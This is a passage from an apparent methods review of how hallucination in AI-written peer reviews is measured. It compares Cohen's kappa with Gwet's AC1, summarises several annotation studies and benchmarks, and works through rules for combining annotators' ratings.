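Cohen's kappa for these ratings is only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which is 0.82 and falls in the range conventionally called "almost perfect". Both measures correct for chance with the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Let $q$ be the share of all ratings that are "Not Correct", which is 201 out of 1,816, or 0.111. If both experts use that label equally often, the estimates are

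$$P_e(\kappa) = q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.803 \qquad P_e(\text{AC1}) = 2q(1-q) = 0.197$$

With observed agreement of 0.858, kappa is (0.858 − 0.803) / 0.197 = 0.28, and AC1 is (0.858 − 0.197) / 0.803 = 0.82. Kim and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa tends to be low when one label is rare. But a study of hallucination is about the rare label, and the high AC1 mostly reflects agreement on the common one. A rater who marked every item "Correct" would match an expert's ratings 89% of the time, more often than the experts matched each other.

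When one expert chose "Not Correct", the other did so only 36% of the time. This is well above the 11% expected by chance, so the experts were detecting something real, and they did better than the annotators in the *CLAIMCHECK* pilot. But the error rate ranges from 4.0% if both experts must reject an item to 18.2% if one rejection is enough, with 11.1% for a typical single expert.

The experts agreed more about AI items (kappa 0.47) than about human ones (0.12). The published agreement figures imply that both experts rejected about 25 of the 340 AI items (7%) and about 11 of the 568 human items (2%). A typical single expert rejected about 14% of AI items and 10% of human items. Requiring two rejections therefore makes the AI reviewers look much worse relative to humans. Perhaps more of the AI reviewers' errors were plain misreadings, while the rejected human items were more often unclear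 or a matter of opinion.

### What expertise adds, and what it costs

The experts could comment on any item, and 260 of the comments that Kim and colleagues classified describe weaknesses of the AI reviews. The largest group, 54 comments, is about ignorance of a field's norms, and another 46 describe demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope. In 37 comments, the expert objected that the paper already contained what the AI reviewer called missing or inadequate. Because comments were optional, these counts indicate what bothered experts but don't measure how often each problem occurred.

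Much of what experts know is more useful for judging a criticism than for checking its facts. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the laboratory, CERN, keeps them internally and nobody expects authors to publish them. The expert called the comment irrelevant, but it was not a hallucination because its premise was true.

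Sometimes only a specialist can tell whether a premise is true. A paper on bacterial communities described a relationship as "universal", and Gemini interpreted this to mean that it held everywhere. The expert pointed out that in physics the word means the data fall on a single curve after rescaling. A careful reader without that background would probably have accepted Gemini's interpretation. Another expert could confirm a criticism about an earlier paper because they had written it.

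Other errors could be caught just by reading the paper carefully. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China failed to correct for a known bias in climate models. The expert cited lines 489–496 of the paper, which describe the correction. Gemini reported that a paper on MRI scanning did not describe its imaging methods, but the methods section opened with a description that had no heading.

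Experts also took some things on trust. One accepted several criticisms as reasonable while admitting that they were not an expert in the analysis being criticized. Another had not run the code that an AI reviewer called faulty, and assumed that the authors had not made the mistake. Experts who rely on trust in this way can accept false criticisms and reject true ones.

Experts can also check a claim against different versions of the source. GPT-5.2 reported a problem with the data files supplied with one paper. The first expert said the downloaded folder contained all of them. The second found the files empty in the copy provided for the study, but located the full versions on the code-sharing site GitHub. Both experts looked carefully, and their disagreement is about which copy counts as the source.

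The experts spent 469 hours on the 3,868 ratings, or about seven minutes per item, including the time to read a paper of about 8,800 words and any supplementary files. That is more than enough time to judge a complaint about a caption but very little for one about a proof or a large program. The experts were recruited by cold email from September 2025 to April 2026 and received no training session. Having a second expert rate the remaining 55 papers would have taken roughly another 240 hours at the same pace, which probably explains why most papers had only one rater.

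### Whole reviews, rated by people with a stake

The AAAI-26 pilot collected opinions more cheaply, from the conference's own authors, reviewers and committee members. Biswas and colleagues attached a questionnaire to each review, human or AI, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated statements about the whole review from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Three of the statements concerned errors by the reviewer:

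- "This review made technical errors in the review"
- "This review provided suggestions that were wrong or unhelpful"
- "This review incorrectly suggested nonexistent work"

AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors in the paper. They also scored higher for making technical errors of their own, and 0.11 points higher for making wrong or unhelpful suggestions. As in the Nature-family study, AI reviewers seemed to find more problems but also make more mistakes.

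None of these scores can be converted into a hallucination rate. A strong answer doesn't show how many errors the rater found, as with the fake-problem question for CriticGPT. The statement about suggestions groups false suggestions with useless ones, as does the "valid and helpful" label that Saunders and colleagues used.

The overall comparison also mixes groups of raters in different proportions. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors gave every review a 0 for quality and everyone else gave every review a 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even though each group rated both kinds of review the same. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group, which avoids this problem, and found larger differences among authors than among reviewers and committee members.

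Authors have an interest in rejecting criticism of their own papers, and there is good evidence that this affects their ratings. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked participants in the AI conference NeurIPS 2022 to rate reviews on a seven-point scale. They then compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, rated by the same author, with one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had similar ratings from people who had not written the paper. Across 418 pairs, authors scored the reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower. They also agreed less, by 1.1 points on a five-point scale, that these reviews showed an adequate understanding of the paper. That question is fairly close to asking whether the reviewer got the paper right.

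This bias may have helped the AI reviews at AAAI-26, which gave no scores or recommendations on acceptance. Human reviews included recommendations, and authors whose papers were rejected in the first round received the questionnaire along with the decision. Some of the authors' stronger preference for AI reviews could come from resentment of the human reviewers who had recommended rejection.

Raters can favor longer reviews even when they have no stake in the paper. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, raising the average length from 268 words to 755, and showed the short or the long version to 458 people who had not reviewed the papers. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on the seven-point scale, and raters were more likely to agree that the reviews' judgements were well supported. AI reviews tend to be long, and respondents at AAAI-26 complained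 about their length, so ratings of whole reviews may overstate the quality of AI reviews.

Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in 100 of the AI reviews through an automatic checker, which flagged ten. They inspected those ten by hand and found one real mistake, a paper listed under the wrong conference. This suggests that the system rarely invented references, but a reference can exist and still not support what the review says about it. In the written feedback on the pilot, "Factual Errors and Misreadings" was among the five most common complaints.

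Authors are still useful for finding such misreadings, because they know their papers better than any outside expert and will notice at once when a review lists something as missing that is in the paper. A questionnaire could ask them to cite the passage that refutes the criticism, and someone without a stake could then check it in a minute or two.

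## Peer-review studies that look for false premises

The scientists who rated the Nature-family reviews used "Not Correct" both for criticisms that misdescribed the paper and for criticisms that judged it badly. Other studies of peer review test only whether a criticism rests on a false statement about the paper. Most examine human-written reviews, which gives a baseline for judging models. But the studies define false statements differently and find very different numbers of them.

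### Sorting deficient sentences by cause

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, built the ReviewCritique dataset from 380 human reviews of 100 natural language processing papers submitted to ICLR or NeurIPS. They also had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus review 20 of the papers. A team of 40 experienced researchers checked every sentence of the human and model reviews, labelling it "deficient" if it misstated or misinterpreted the paper, gave no constructive feedback, was overly subjective or offensive, or criticised the paper without evidence. They explained each label and sorted the deficient sentences into 23 error types.

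The annotators called 6.27% of the sentences in human reviews deficient, compared with 13.97% in model reviews. The models look twice as bad, but most of their deficient sentences did not misstate the paper. The largest group, about 30%, asked for work beyond the paper's scope. Only four of the error types are clearly about getting the paper wrong, and the published percentages imply these counts:

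| Error | Human reviews (11,376 sentences) | Model reviews (1,611 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding what the paper says | 163 | 22 |
| Overlooking something the paper states | 140 | 13 |
| Summarizing the paper inaccurately | 41 | 3 |
| Stating something the paper doesn't support | 2 | 17 |
| Total | 346 (3.0%) | 55 (3.4%) |

Misreadings of the paper therefore make up about half of the deficient human sentences and a quarter of the deficient model sentences. As a share of all sentences, the two rates are so close that the difference could easily be chance. But people mostly misunderstood or overlooked things, while the models were about 60 times as likely as people to state something with no support in the paper. That ratio is rough because it rests on 19 sentences, and the models are long out of date.

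The comparison may also favour the models. Annotators read the authors' replies to the human reviews, and authors tend to point out what a reviewer has missed. No author had replied to the model reviews, so annotators had less help finding the errors in them. A separate group of annotators labelled the model reviews, and Du and colleagues report no kappa or alpha for either group.

The quality of the papers seems to matter too. The models misstated the paper in 4.3% of their sentences about accepted papers and 2.5% of those about rejected ones. Human reviewers showed the opposite pattern, at 2.7% and 3.5%. Du and colleagues suggest that the models made the same generic criticisms of every paper, which would more often be wrong about a good one. With only ten accepted and ten rejected papers, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to compare hallucination rates from papers of different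 quality.

### Rebuilding the argument behind a weakness

*ReviewScore* calls a weakness "misinformed" if it is incorrect or has an incorrect premise, and a question misinformed if the reviewed paper already answers it. The researchers settled on these tests after three graduate students independently judged reviews of ten papers. When one student called a comment out of scope, minor or unclear, the other two usually disagreed, but at least two of the three usually noticed misreadings and already answered questions.

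Students still gave different scores to weaknesses that combined true and false premises, because they had to decide how much each premise mattered. *ReviewScore* therefore separates the premises before anyone rates them:

1. A language model copies out the reviewer's conclusion and the reasons given for it.
2. The model reads the paper and rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, adding any unstated premises that the conclusion needs. It also translates each line into a logical formula.
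3. A program called a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If it doesn't, or if the argument is circular, the model tries again.
4. The model translates the formulas back into English and judges whether they still represent what the reviewer wrote. If they don't, it goes back to step 2, for up to ten rounds in total.

With these checks, the conclusion followed from the premises 100% of the time, compared with 89.5% without them. People's average rating of how faithful the reconstructions were to the reviewer rose from 2.9 to 4.5 out of 5.

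People then rate each premise from 1 to 5 for factuality. They choose what to check it against, which can be the paper, another paper it refers to or their own knowledge. They also give it a weight from 0 to 2, where 0 means that the premise is trivially true. Take the false criticism of the invented sleep-app paper, "Because participants reported their own sleep, the results are unconvincing." One possible reconstruction, with invented ratings, is:

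| Premise | Checked against | Factuality | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants reported their own sleep. | The paper | 1 | 2 |
| People's reports of their own sleep are often inaccurate. | The rater's knowledge | 5 | 2 |
| If the data come from reports that are often inaccurate, the results are unconvincing. | The rater's knowledge | 5 | 0 |

The reviewer stated only the first premise. *ReviewScore* has two ways of combining the ratings. Under the logical rule, an argument fails if any premise scores 1 or 2, so this weakness is misinformed. The alternative is a weighted average of the factuality scores $f_i$ with weights $w_i$:

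$$\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{2 \times 1 + 2 \times 5 + 0 \times 5}{2 + 2 + 0} = 3$$

A score of 3 counts as not misinformed, so averaging can hide a plainly false premise. The logical rule is better for finding hallucinations, but it can mark a sound argument as misinformed because of one careless rating.

The third premise of this argument still contains the evaluative judgement. This is a problem for the criticism that 60 participants are far too few. Its factual premise is true, but the reconstruction would need another premise, such as "A study with 60 participants is too small to support this conclusion." A rater who thinks 60 is plenty would give that premise a 1 or a 2, and the weakness would count as misinformed even though it contains no false claim about the paper. To measure hallucination, it would be better to count only the premises that raters checked against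 the paper. *ReviewScore* has raters record which premises those are, so they would be easy to count.

The reconstruction can also lose a factual claim. In one real review, the reviewer complained that a paper on prompting language models "lacks insights on key questions". The reviewer asked whether a model could break down questions very unlike its examples, and what made it combine the partial answers correctly. The final reconstruction has a premise about only the first question, because one unanswered question is enough to imply the conclusion. If the paper had answered the second, the raters would have had no premise to mark as false.

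### How often people were misinformed, and how far raters agreed

Fifteen graduate students rated weaknesses and questions from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed.

Not all of these are hallucinations. One weakness, "The improvement is quite limited compared with other long-tailed learning methods", was classed as misinformed because three students rated it 2, 2 and 3, but the ratings depend partly on how small an improvement has to be to count as limited. A question that the paper already answers wastes the authors' time but contains no false claim. Rewriting it as a statement, as Gusev's extraction instructions require, would turn it into a false absence claim.

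The percentages may also be higher than for typical papers, because the students chose the papers themselves and some had since become well known, such as ReAct, a method for getting language models to alternate between reasoning and acting. Criticism of a successful paper is probably wrong more often than usual, and students who knew that a method had worked may have judged its early critics more harshly.

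Three students rated each paper's reviews. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.254 to 0.663 across the five groups of students, with a median of 0.489. The median is much higher than the 0.131 for agreement scores in the *CLAIMCHECK* pilot, but even the best group fell just short of the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. The students had already rechecked the items on which their scores differed by two points or more, without seeing one another's scores. Most of the remaining disagreements came from students who knew less about the papers' topics.

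Median agreement was higher for questions (0.554) than for weaknesses with supporting reasons (0.457) or without them (0.392). A bare statement such as "the findings are somewhat trivial" gives a rater little to check.

Eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, repeated the ratings. Their agreement with the students was mostly between 0.3 and 0.4 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. For weaknesses that came with reasons, GPT-5's kappa rose from 0.18 when it rated each weakness as a whole to 0.37 when it rated each premise separately. Other models also improved, which is good evidence for splitting criticisms into premises before rating them.

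These models are out of date, and the researchers didn't give them the papers' figures or appendices. A model could not have refuted a complaint about a missing experiment if the experiment was in an appendix. Some disagreements were about how strictly to rate a premise. All three students gave a 5 to the premise that a method uses the prompt "let's do this step by step", but Claude Sonnet 4 gave it a 2 because the actual wording was "Let's think step by step".

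### Planting false claims in real reviews

Finding natural hallucinations takes a lot of expert time, so Lin and colleagues made artificial ones. Their benchmark, HalluPeer, uses the broad definition, under which a hallucination is a claim that the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support. It leaves out tone, unfair judgements of novelty and opinions about future work.

They started from nine broad types of error: wrong numbers, wrong names, facts wrongly combined, wrong attribution, overgeneralization, faulty reasoning, exaggeration, errors of time or certainty, and misread words. Language models divided these into subtypes specific to reviews, and people merged the ones that overlapped. For example, "wrong number" contains "year discrepancy", which contains "citation year substitution". The finished taxonomy has 205 types at the most specific level, each with instructions for producing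 the error. None of the nine broad types is for absence claims, though some subtypes may cover them. This is surprising because overlooking something the paper states was the second most common error in the human reviews that Du and colleagues studied.

To plant an error, a model labels each sentence of a human review by topic and finds error types that suit it. Qwen3-32B then rewrites the sentence to introduce an error. In a review of the sleep-app paper, "The study had only 60 participants" might become "The study had only 16 participants". Finally, the model discards the new sentence if it means the same as the old one.

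This last check compares the new sentence with the old one, not with the paper, so it can't confirm that the new sentence is false. For example, replacing "The app's effect is small" with "The app's effect is negligible" changes the meaning, but the new sentence may only be a harsher opinion. Some of the benchmark's hallucinations could therefore be the kind of judgement its definition excludes.

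Detectors easily mistake legitimate criticism for hallucination. Those built for summaries look for a passage that supports each sentence, but fair criticism often has no such passage because papers rarely list their own faults. The sleep-app paper, for example, has no passage stating that 60 participants are too few. Reviewers also repeat a paper's exaggerated claims to dispute them, and a detector may then attribute the exaggeration to the reviewer.

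General-purpose models also had trouble with this. When GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a whole review contained a planted error, it caught 89% of the altered reviews, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 73% of the clean ones. Llama-3.3-70B missed 78% of the altered reviews. GPT-5.2 did better on single sentences, answering 80% correctly.

A version of Qwen3-32B trained on planted errors classified 90% of whole reviews correctly. But its training and test errors came from the same procedure, so it may have learned to detect the editing rather than the errors. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with errors written by two other models, and the results hardly changed. The detector therefore probably didn't rely on patterns specific to one model, but it could still have relied on traces that any such edit leaves, such as a sentence that clashes with the rest of the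 review.

### What planted errors can show about natural ones

Lin and colleagues also tried the detectors on real errors. Two experts compared 1,161 human reviews from NeurIPS 2024 with the papers and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of about 1.7%. A detector trained only on planted errors flagged all 20. However, it also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews. If $\pi$ is the share of reviews with a hallucination, $t$ the share of those that the detector flags and $f$ the share of clean reviews it flags, the share of its flags that are correct is

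$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{1 \times 0.017}{1 \times 0.017 + 0.221 \times 0.983} \approx 0.07$$

On reviews with planted errors, 87% of the same detector's flags were correct. The share is lower on real reviews largely because errors are rarer there, whereas about half of the reviews in the planted-error test had one. A detector that looks reliable on a balanced benchmark can be wrong about nearly everything it flags in real reviews.

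Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, found 17 of the 20 real hallucinations and wrongly flagged only three or four other reviews, so more than 80% of its flags were correct. Twenty cases are too few to rank the two methods precisely, but the general model would be far more useful for most purposes.

Planted errors can test whether a person or program catches a known type of mistake, but they can't show how common hallucinations are, since the researcher decides how many to plant. They may also be easier to find than natural errors. A planted error changes a phrase in one sentence, whereas a reviewer who has misunderstood a method may write a whole paragraph consistent with the misunderstanding. The 20 natural errors came from human reviewers, so they don't show how well the detectors would catch hallucinations in model-written reviews.

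### Why AI reviews had fewer clear inventions

*Sem-Detect* compares human and AI reviews of 30 ICLR 2021 papers and reports fewer hallucinated claims in the AI reviews. An automatic pipeline counted an average of 0.32 hallucinated claims per human review. The average for AI reviews ranged from 0.03 (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 0.17 (Qwen3-235B).

The pipeline first removes the claims that nobody could check against the paper, such as "the document is well-written", which make up about a quarter of the total. Gemini 3.0 Flash then reads the paper, the review and one claim, and labels the claim "contradicted" or "pass". A wrong number counts as contradicted only if it defines a critical part of the method or experiments, the reviewer presents it as coming from the paper, and the paper gives a different one.

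*Sem-Detect* misleadingly describes the claims that aren't hallucinated as "unverifiable". "Pass" covers true claims, claims that can't be settled from the reviewed paper, and false claims that might come from an honest misunderstanding. The last group makes it hard to classify claims that something is missing from a paper. A reviewer who says that the sleep-app paper never explains its recruitment has probably missed the appendix, so the claim should pass. Yet one of *Sem-Detect*'s examples of a hallucination is the statement that a method "has not been evaluated on open-source LLMs" when the reviewed paper reports such experiments, which a reviewer could also have missed.

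The researchers suggest that AI reviews contain fewer hallucinations because they are more cautious and superficial, and so make fewer specific claims. Their data allow a partial test of this explanation. AI reviews of ICLR 2021 papers averaged 32.5 claims, compared with 23.2 for human reviews, so the AI reviews didn't make fewer claims overall. Human reviews had about 1.4 hallucinations per hundred claims, compared with 0.5 for Qwen's reviews and 0.1 for DeepSeek's.

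Vagueness alone can't explain the difference, though the AI claims could still have been vaguer. Suppose people and models were equally likely to be wrong when they made a checkable claim. Then even if every human claim was checkable, only about 12 of the 32 claims in a Qwen review and about 2 of the 32 in a DeepSeek review could be, and the filter would have removed clearly more than a quarter of all claims.

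More plausibly, the AI reviews made checkable but easy claims, such as restatements of the abstract. Du and colleagues found that earlier models wrote less specific reviews than people did. On their measure, which falls when a reviewer repeats similar sentences within a review or across papers, human reviews scored 6.04 and model reviews between 3.34 and 4.09. But the experts who rated the Nature-family reviews found the correct AI criticisms significant more often than the human ones, which does not suggest superficial reading. A better test would compare error rates within one kind of claim. *Sem-Detect* already sorts claims into five categories, including restatements and evaluations, so its researchers could do this without new annotation.

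The judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, may also be part of the explanation. It could misread a paper in the same way as an AI reviewer and accept the resulting claim, especially since two of the four AI reviewers were earlier Gemini models. The researchers checked verdicts by hand and call them largely accurate, but they don't say how many they checked.

### Comments on figures the model never saw

In *CoCoReviewBench*, the AI reviewer DeepReview-14B criticised axis labels it had never seen. If the labels happened to be unclear, a rater with the full paper would call the comment correct, even though the model had made it up.

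Ratings of factual consistency can't detect remarks about figures the critic never saw, because raters compare each claim with the source document and not with what the critic was given. Researchers can test for such remarks cheaply, without experts, by giving a model papers without their figures and counting its remarks about colours, axis labels or legibility. The count should leave out remarks about captions, or about whether the text explains a figure, since the model could have read those. A low count would show that the model rarely makes up details of missing figures, but not that it describes figures accurately when it has them.

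### How many false statements human reviews contain

*CoCoReviewBench* also estimates how often human reviewers are wrong, using the public discussions of 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Language models match each criticism with the authors' reply. If the authors say the criticism is wrong, a model uses the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer sums up the case for or against the paper, to judge who was right. In 36.8% of reviews, at least one disputed criticism was judged wrong, usually because the reviewer had misunderstood the paper or missed a detail.

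This method draws on the people who know the paper best, and it works on thousands of papers. But a meta-review may not mention the disputed point, and then the model has to guess. Authors also have an interest in rejecting criticism, and, as Du and colleagues point out, they sometimes give in to a mistaken reviewer to avoid an argument. For these reasons, the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

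The five studies can be roughly compared by converting their results into errors per human review:

| Study | How it found errors | Errors per human review |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Two experts compared reviews with the papers | 0.02 |
| *Sem-Detect* | A model flagged only clear contradictions | 0.32 |
| *CoCoReviewBench* | Authors objected and the meta-review supported them | At least 0.37 |
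| *ReviewScore* | Graduate students rated weaknesses and their premises | About 0.4, without questions |
| Du and colleagues | Experts read the papers, reviews and authors' replies | 0.9 |

The highest figure is about 50 times the lowest, although all the reviews come from the same two conferences. Differences in definition explain some of this gap, but Lin and colleagues have one of the broadest definitions and by far the lowest rate. The time annotators had for each review may matter more. Du and colleagues gave each annotator one paper a week, together with the authors' replies, while the two experts in the other study had 1,161 reviews to check. The experts may have missed many errors, in which case some of the detections counted as false alarms were real hallucinations.

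There is some evidence against this. Experts also checked 200 passages that a detector had flagged in other NeurIPS reviews and confirmed only 11 as hallucinations. They had been told where to look, so they must also have been strict about what they accepted. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to compare an AI reviewer's rate from one study with a human rate from another. An AI reviewer that made 0.3 false statements per review would have 15 times the human rate found by Lin and colleagues, but a third of the human rate found by Du and colleagues.

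## Turning "completely disagree" ratings into a hallucination rate

The proxy behind a count of "completely disagree" ratings is a simple fraction. If annotators rate $n$ claims and $n_1$ of them get the lowest rating, the hallucination rate is

$$H = \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Annotators may rate the same claim differently, so the researcher has to decide when a claim counts as having the lowest rating. The researcher also has to decide whether to include claims marked "cannot tell" in the denominator. If 10 of 200 claims get the lowest rating and annotators mark another 40 "cannot tell", the rate is 5% with those 40 included and 6.3% without them.

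None of the critique studies described so far reports this fraction as its hallucination rate, so it is better treated as a design choice than as an established measure. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) collected suitable ratings in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. They split reviews of two British grant proposals into claims, 302 from human reviewers and 198 from models. Annotators judged whether each claim was valid, then rated their agreement with it from "strong disagree" to "strong agree". Fleiss' kappa for the agreement ratings was 0.78, far higher than the alpha of 0.131 in the *CLAIMCHECK* pilot, though many of the claims were praise, which may be easier to agree on. Thorne and colleagues chart the agreement ratings but don't report the share of "strong disagree".

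Other studies report hallucination rates but ask raters different questions. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an earlier study in which annotators marked each sentence of AI feedback on student projects as hallucinated or not. Hallucinated content made up 27.1% of the feedback from one system and 23.5% from another, and the annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.693. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to rate answers to questions and counts any score below 5 out of 10 as a hallucination. Its rubric describes scores of 4 and 5 together as "noticeable problems", so the cut-off splits that category. Counting only the lowest rating avoids this problem, but the rate then depends on how annotators understand that one rating.

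### Two annotators and 200 claims

Suppose a model writes 25 critiques with eight claims each, and two annotators rate all 200 claims from 1 to 5.

| | Second annotator gives 1 | Second annotator gives 2–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator gives 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First annotator gives 2–5 | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

If a 1 from either annotator is enough, 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 claims count as hallucinations, or 8%. If both annotators have to give a 1, only 4 claims count, or 2%. Each annotator gave 10 claims a 1, so the average of their individual rates is 5%. The highest rate is four times the lowest, although all three come from the same ratings, and a reader who sees only one of them can't work out the others.

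The annotators agree on whether to give a 1 for 188 of the 200 claims, or 94%. Each annotator gives a 1 to 5% of claims, so the chance agreement for Cohen's kappa is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

Gwet's AC1, the measure that Kim and colleagues preferred for their ratings of AI reviews, estimates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of 1s. Here that is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so

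$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.94 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} \approx 0.93$$

### Why kappa is 0.37 and AC1 is 0.93

The gap between kappa and AC1 is easier to understand as a number of disagreements. If the two annotators gave 1s at random, at their usual rate, they would disagree on 9.5% of the claims, or 19. Kappa uses that as its chance level. The annotators actually disagreed on 12, so kappa is 1 − 12/19, or 0.37. AC1 uses a chance level of 181 disagreements, so it is 1 − 12/181, or 0.93.

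Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 define chance agreement differently. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, explain that Gwet treats a rating as random only when the annotator is unsure how to classify something. If nearly every claim is obviously sound, few agreements come from guessing, so the correction for chance should be small. This reasoning has some merit, because an annotator who finds the passage that supports a claim and gives the claim a 5 isn't guessing. When almost every claim is sound, kappa still attributes most agreement on such ratings to chance.

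But AC1 can be high even if annotators agree on the 1s only by chance. Two annotators who each gave a 1 to a random 5% of claims would agree 90.5% of the time. Their kappa would be 0, but their AC1 would be 0.90. So the 0.93 in the example is much less impressive than it looks. Kim and colleagues reported an AC1 of 0.82, and the same calculation for their ratings gives 0.75 for random raters.

Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, conclude that AC1 is better than kappa. They compared the two measures on psychiatric diagnoses of 67 patients. One pair of raters assessed eight of the patients for one personality disorder. Both raters said "no" for seven patients, and only one said "yes" for the eighth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.86. They consider the AC1 figure more sensible because it is close to the raw agreement of 88%. But kappa seems more accurate for someone counting positive cases,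 since the two raters never agreed on one. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, also favour AC1, for rating the quality of clinical trials.

The verbal labels for these numbers add to the confusion. The scale on which 0.82 counts as "almost perfect" was made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1.

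Kappa and AC1 are equal when the labels are evenly split. In *CrossHallu* (2026), a human expert and GPT-4o agreed on 91.1% of hallucination labels, and both kappa and AC1 were 0.82, which is possible only if about half of the labels were "hallucinated". Agreement measured on a balanced sample would probably not carry over to critiques in which 3% or 5% of the claims are false.

AC1 can also be low. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), human reviewers judged whether data analyses by AI agents had major errors, and their average AC1 was only 0.30. Since AC1's estimate of chance agreement can't exceed 0.5, pairs of reviewers must have disagreed at least 35% of the time on average. A low AC1 is therefore clear evidence of a problem, even though AC1 can be high just because one label is rare.

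AC2, the version of AC1 for rating scales, is even more lenient because it counts near misses as partial agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated AI summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. On one quality, they gave the same rating to only 64.3% of the issues, but AC2 was 0.93 because most ratings were close to 5.

Reporting raw agreement, without a correction for chance, doesn't help. Thorne and colleagues report only raw agreement for their validity question, 89.5%, and argue that Fleiss' kappa is unsuitable because most claims are valid. But if annotators called 5% of the claims invalid, they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone. It is best to print the four counts, so that readers can calculate any measure they like. It is also useful to report how often one annotator confirms a 1 from the other. In the example, this is 4 out of 10, or 40%, which describes the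 reliability of the 1s better than 0.37 or 0.93 does.

For a longer scale, the counts should use the same cut-off as the rate. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) does this for 73 claims that two people scored for problems. It treats a claim as having a genuine problem if it scores at least 3, and reports a kappa of 0.62 for whether claims met that cut-off. The two people gave the same score to 58% of the claims and scores within one point of each other to 96%.

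### Ways to combine the annotators

With three annotators, more rules are possible. The table applies four of them to invented ratings. In the last column, a claim counts as a hallucination if its mean rating is 2 or lower.

| Ratings | At least one 1 | Majority of 1s | All 1s | Mean of 2 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (1.0) |
| 1, 1, 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No (2.3) |
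| 1, 5, 5 | Yes | No | No | No (3.7) |
| 3, 4, 4 | No | No | No | No (3.7) |
| 2, 2, 2 | No | No | No | Yes (2.0) |

The mean is the worst of these rules. Ratings of 1, 5 and 5 average 3.7, the same as ratings of 3, 4 and 4. But three people who choose 3, 4 and 4 think the claim is mostly right, while with 1, 5 and 5, the person who chose 1 has either made a mistake or found something the others missed. The mean can also count a claim as a hallucination when nobody gave it a 1 (2, 2 and 2), yet leave out one that two of the three annotators completely disagreed with (1, 1 and 5).

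A majority vote protects the rate against one careless annotator. In a study of chatbot answers, Chang and colleagues had ten outside annotators repeat the researchers' hallucination labelling, with five people rating each response. The majority matched the researchers 90% of the time, although agreement among individuals was only moderate. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) used a majority vote to judge whether the plot holes that models reported in published stories were legitimate. For each model, the majority accepted at most 23% of the plot holes reported in stories the benchmark had classed as free of them. The models tested, such as o3-mini, are old, but the question suits critiques because annotators judge directly whether the alleged fault exists.

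Voting works less well for claims that a paper omits something. Suppose a critique says that the sleep-app paper never explains how it recruited participants. Two annotators search the paper, find nothing and give the claim a 5. The third finds the explanation in the appendix and gives it a 1. A majority vote would discard the only correct rating. Asking annotators to cite the passage that refutes a claim would solve this.

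With only two annotators, a majority is the same as unanimity, so many studies bring in a third person to adjudicate. They do it in different ways:

- In the insurance study *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a project leader could step in when two ratings on a five-point scale differed by at least two points. The leader didn't see the original ratings.
- Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had a person settle every disagreement between two models that labelled claims from peer reviews. The person saw both labels in random order, without knowing which model had chosen which, and could reject both.
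- *VeriTrail* (2025) generally used the majority label. But the researcher's label replaced it where the annotators had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions, and also decided claims without a majority.

The two-point trigger is unsuitable for counting 1s because a claim rated 1 by one annotator and 2 by another never reaches the adjudicator, even though that one-point difference determines whether it counts as a hallucination. A better rule is to adjudicate every claim that some but not all annotators rated 1. In the worked example, that means adjudicating only 12 claims, and the final rate would fall between 2% and 8%, depending on how many of the 1s the adjudicator upheld.

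Hiding the ratings stops the adjudicator from deferring to them, but it also hides the annotators' reasons, and the adjudicator may then miss the same appendix that other annotators missed. A sensible compromise is to show the adjudicator the passages that annotators cited but not the ratings.

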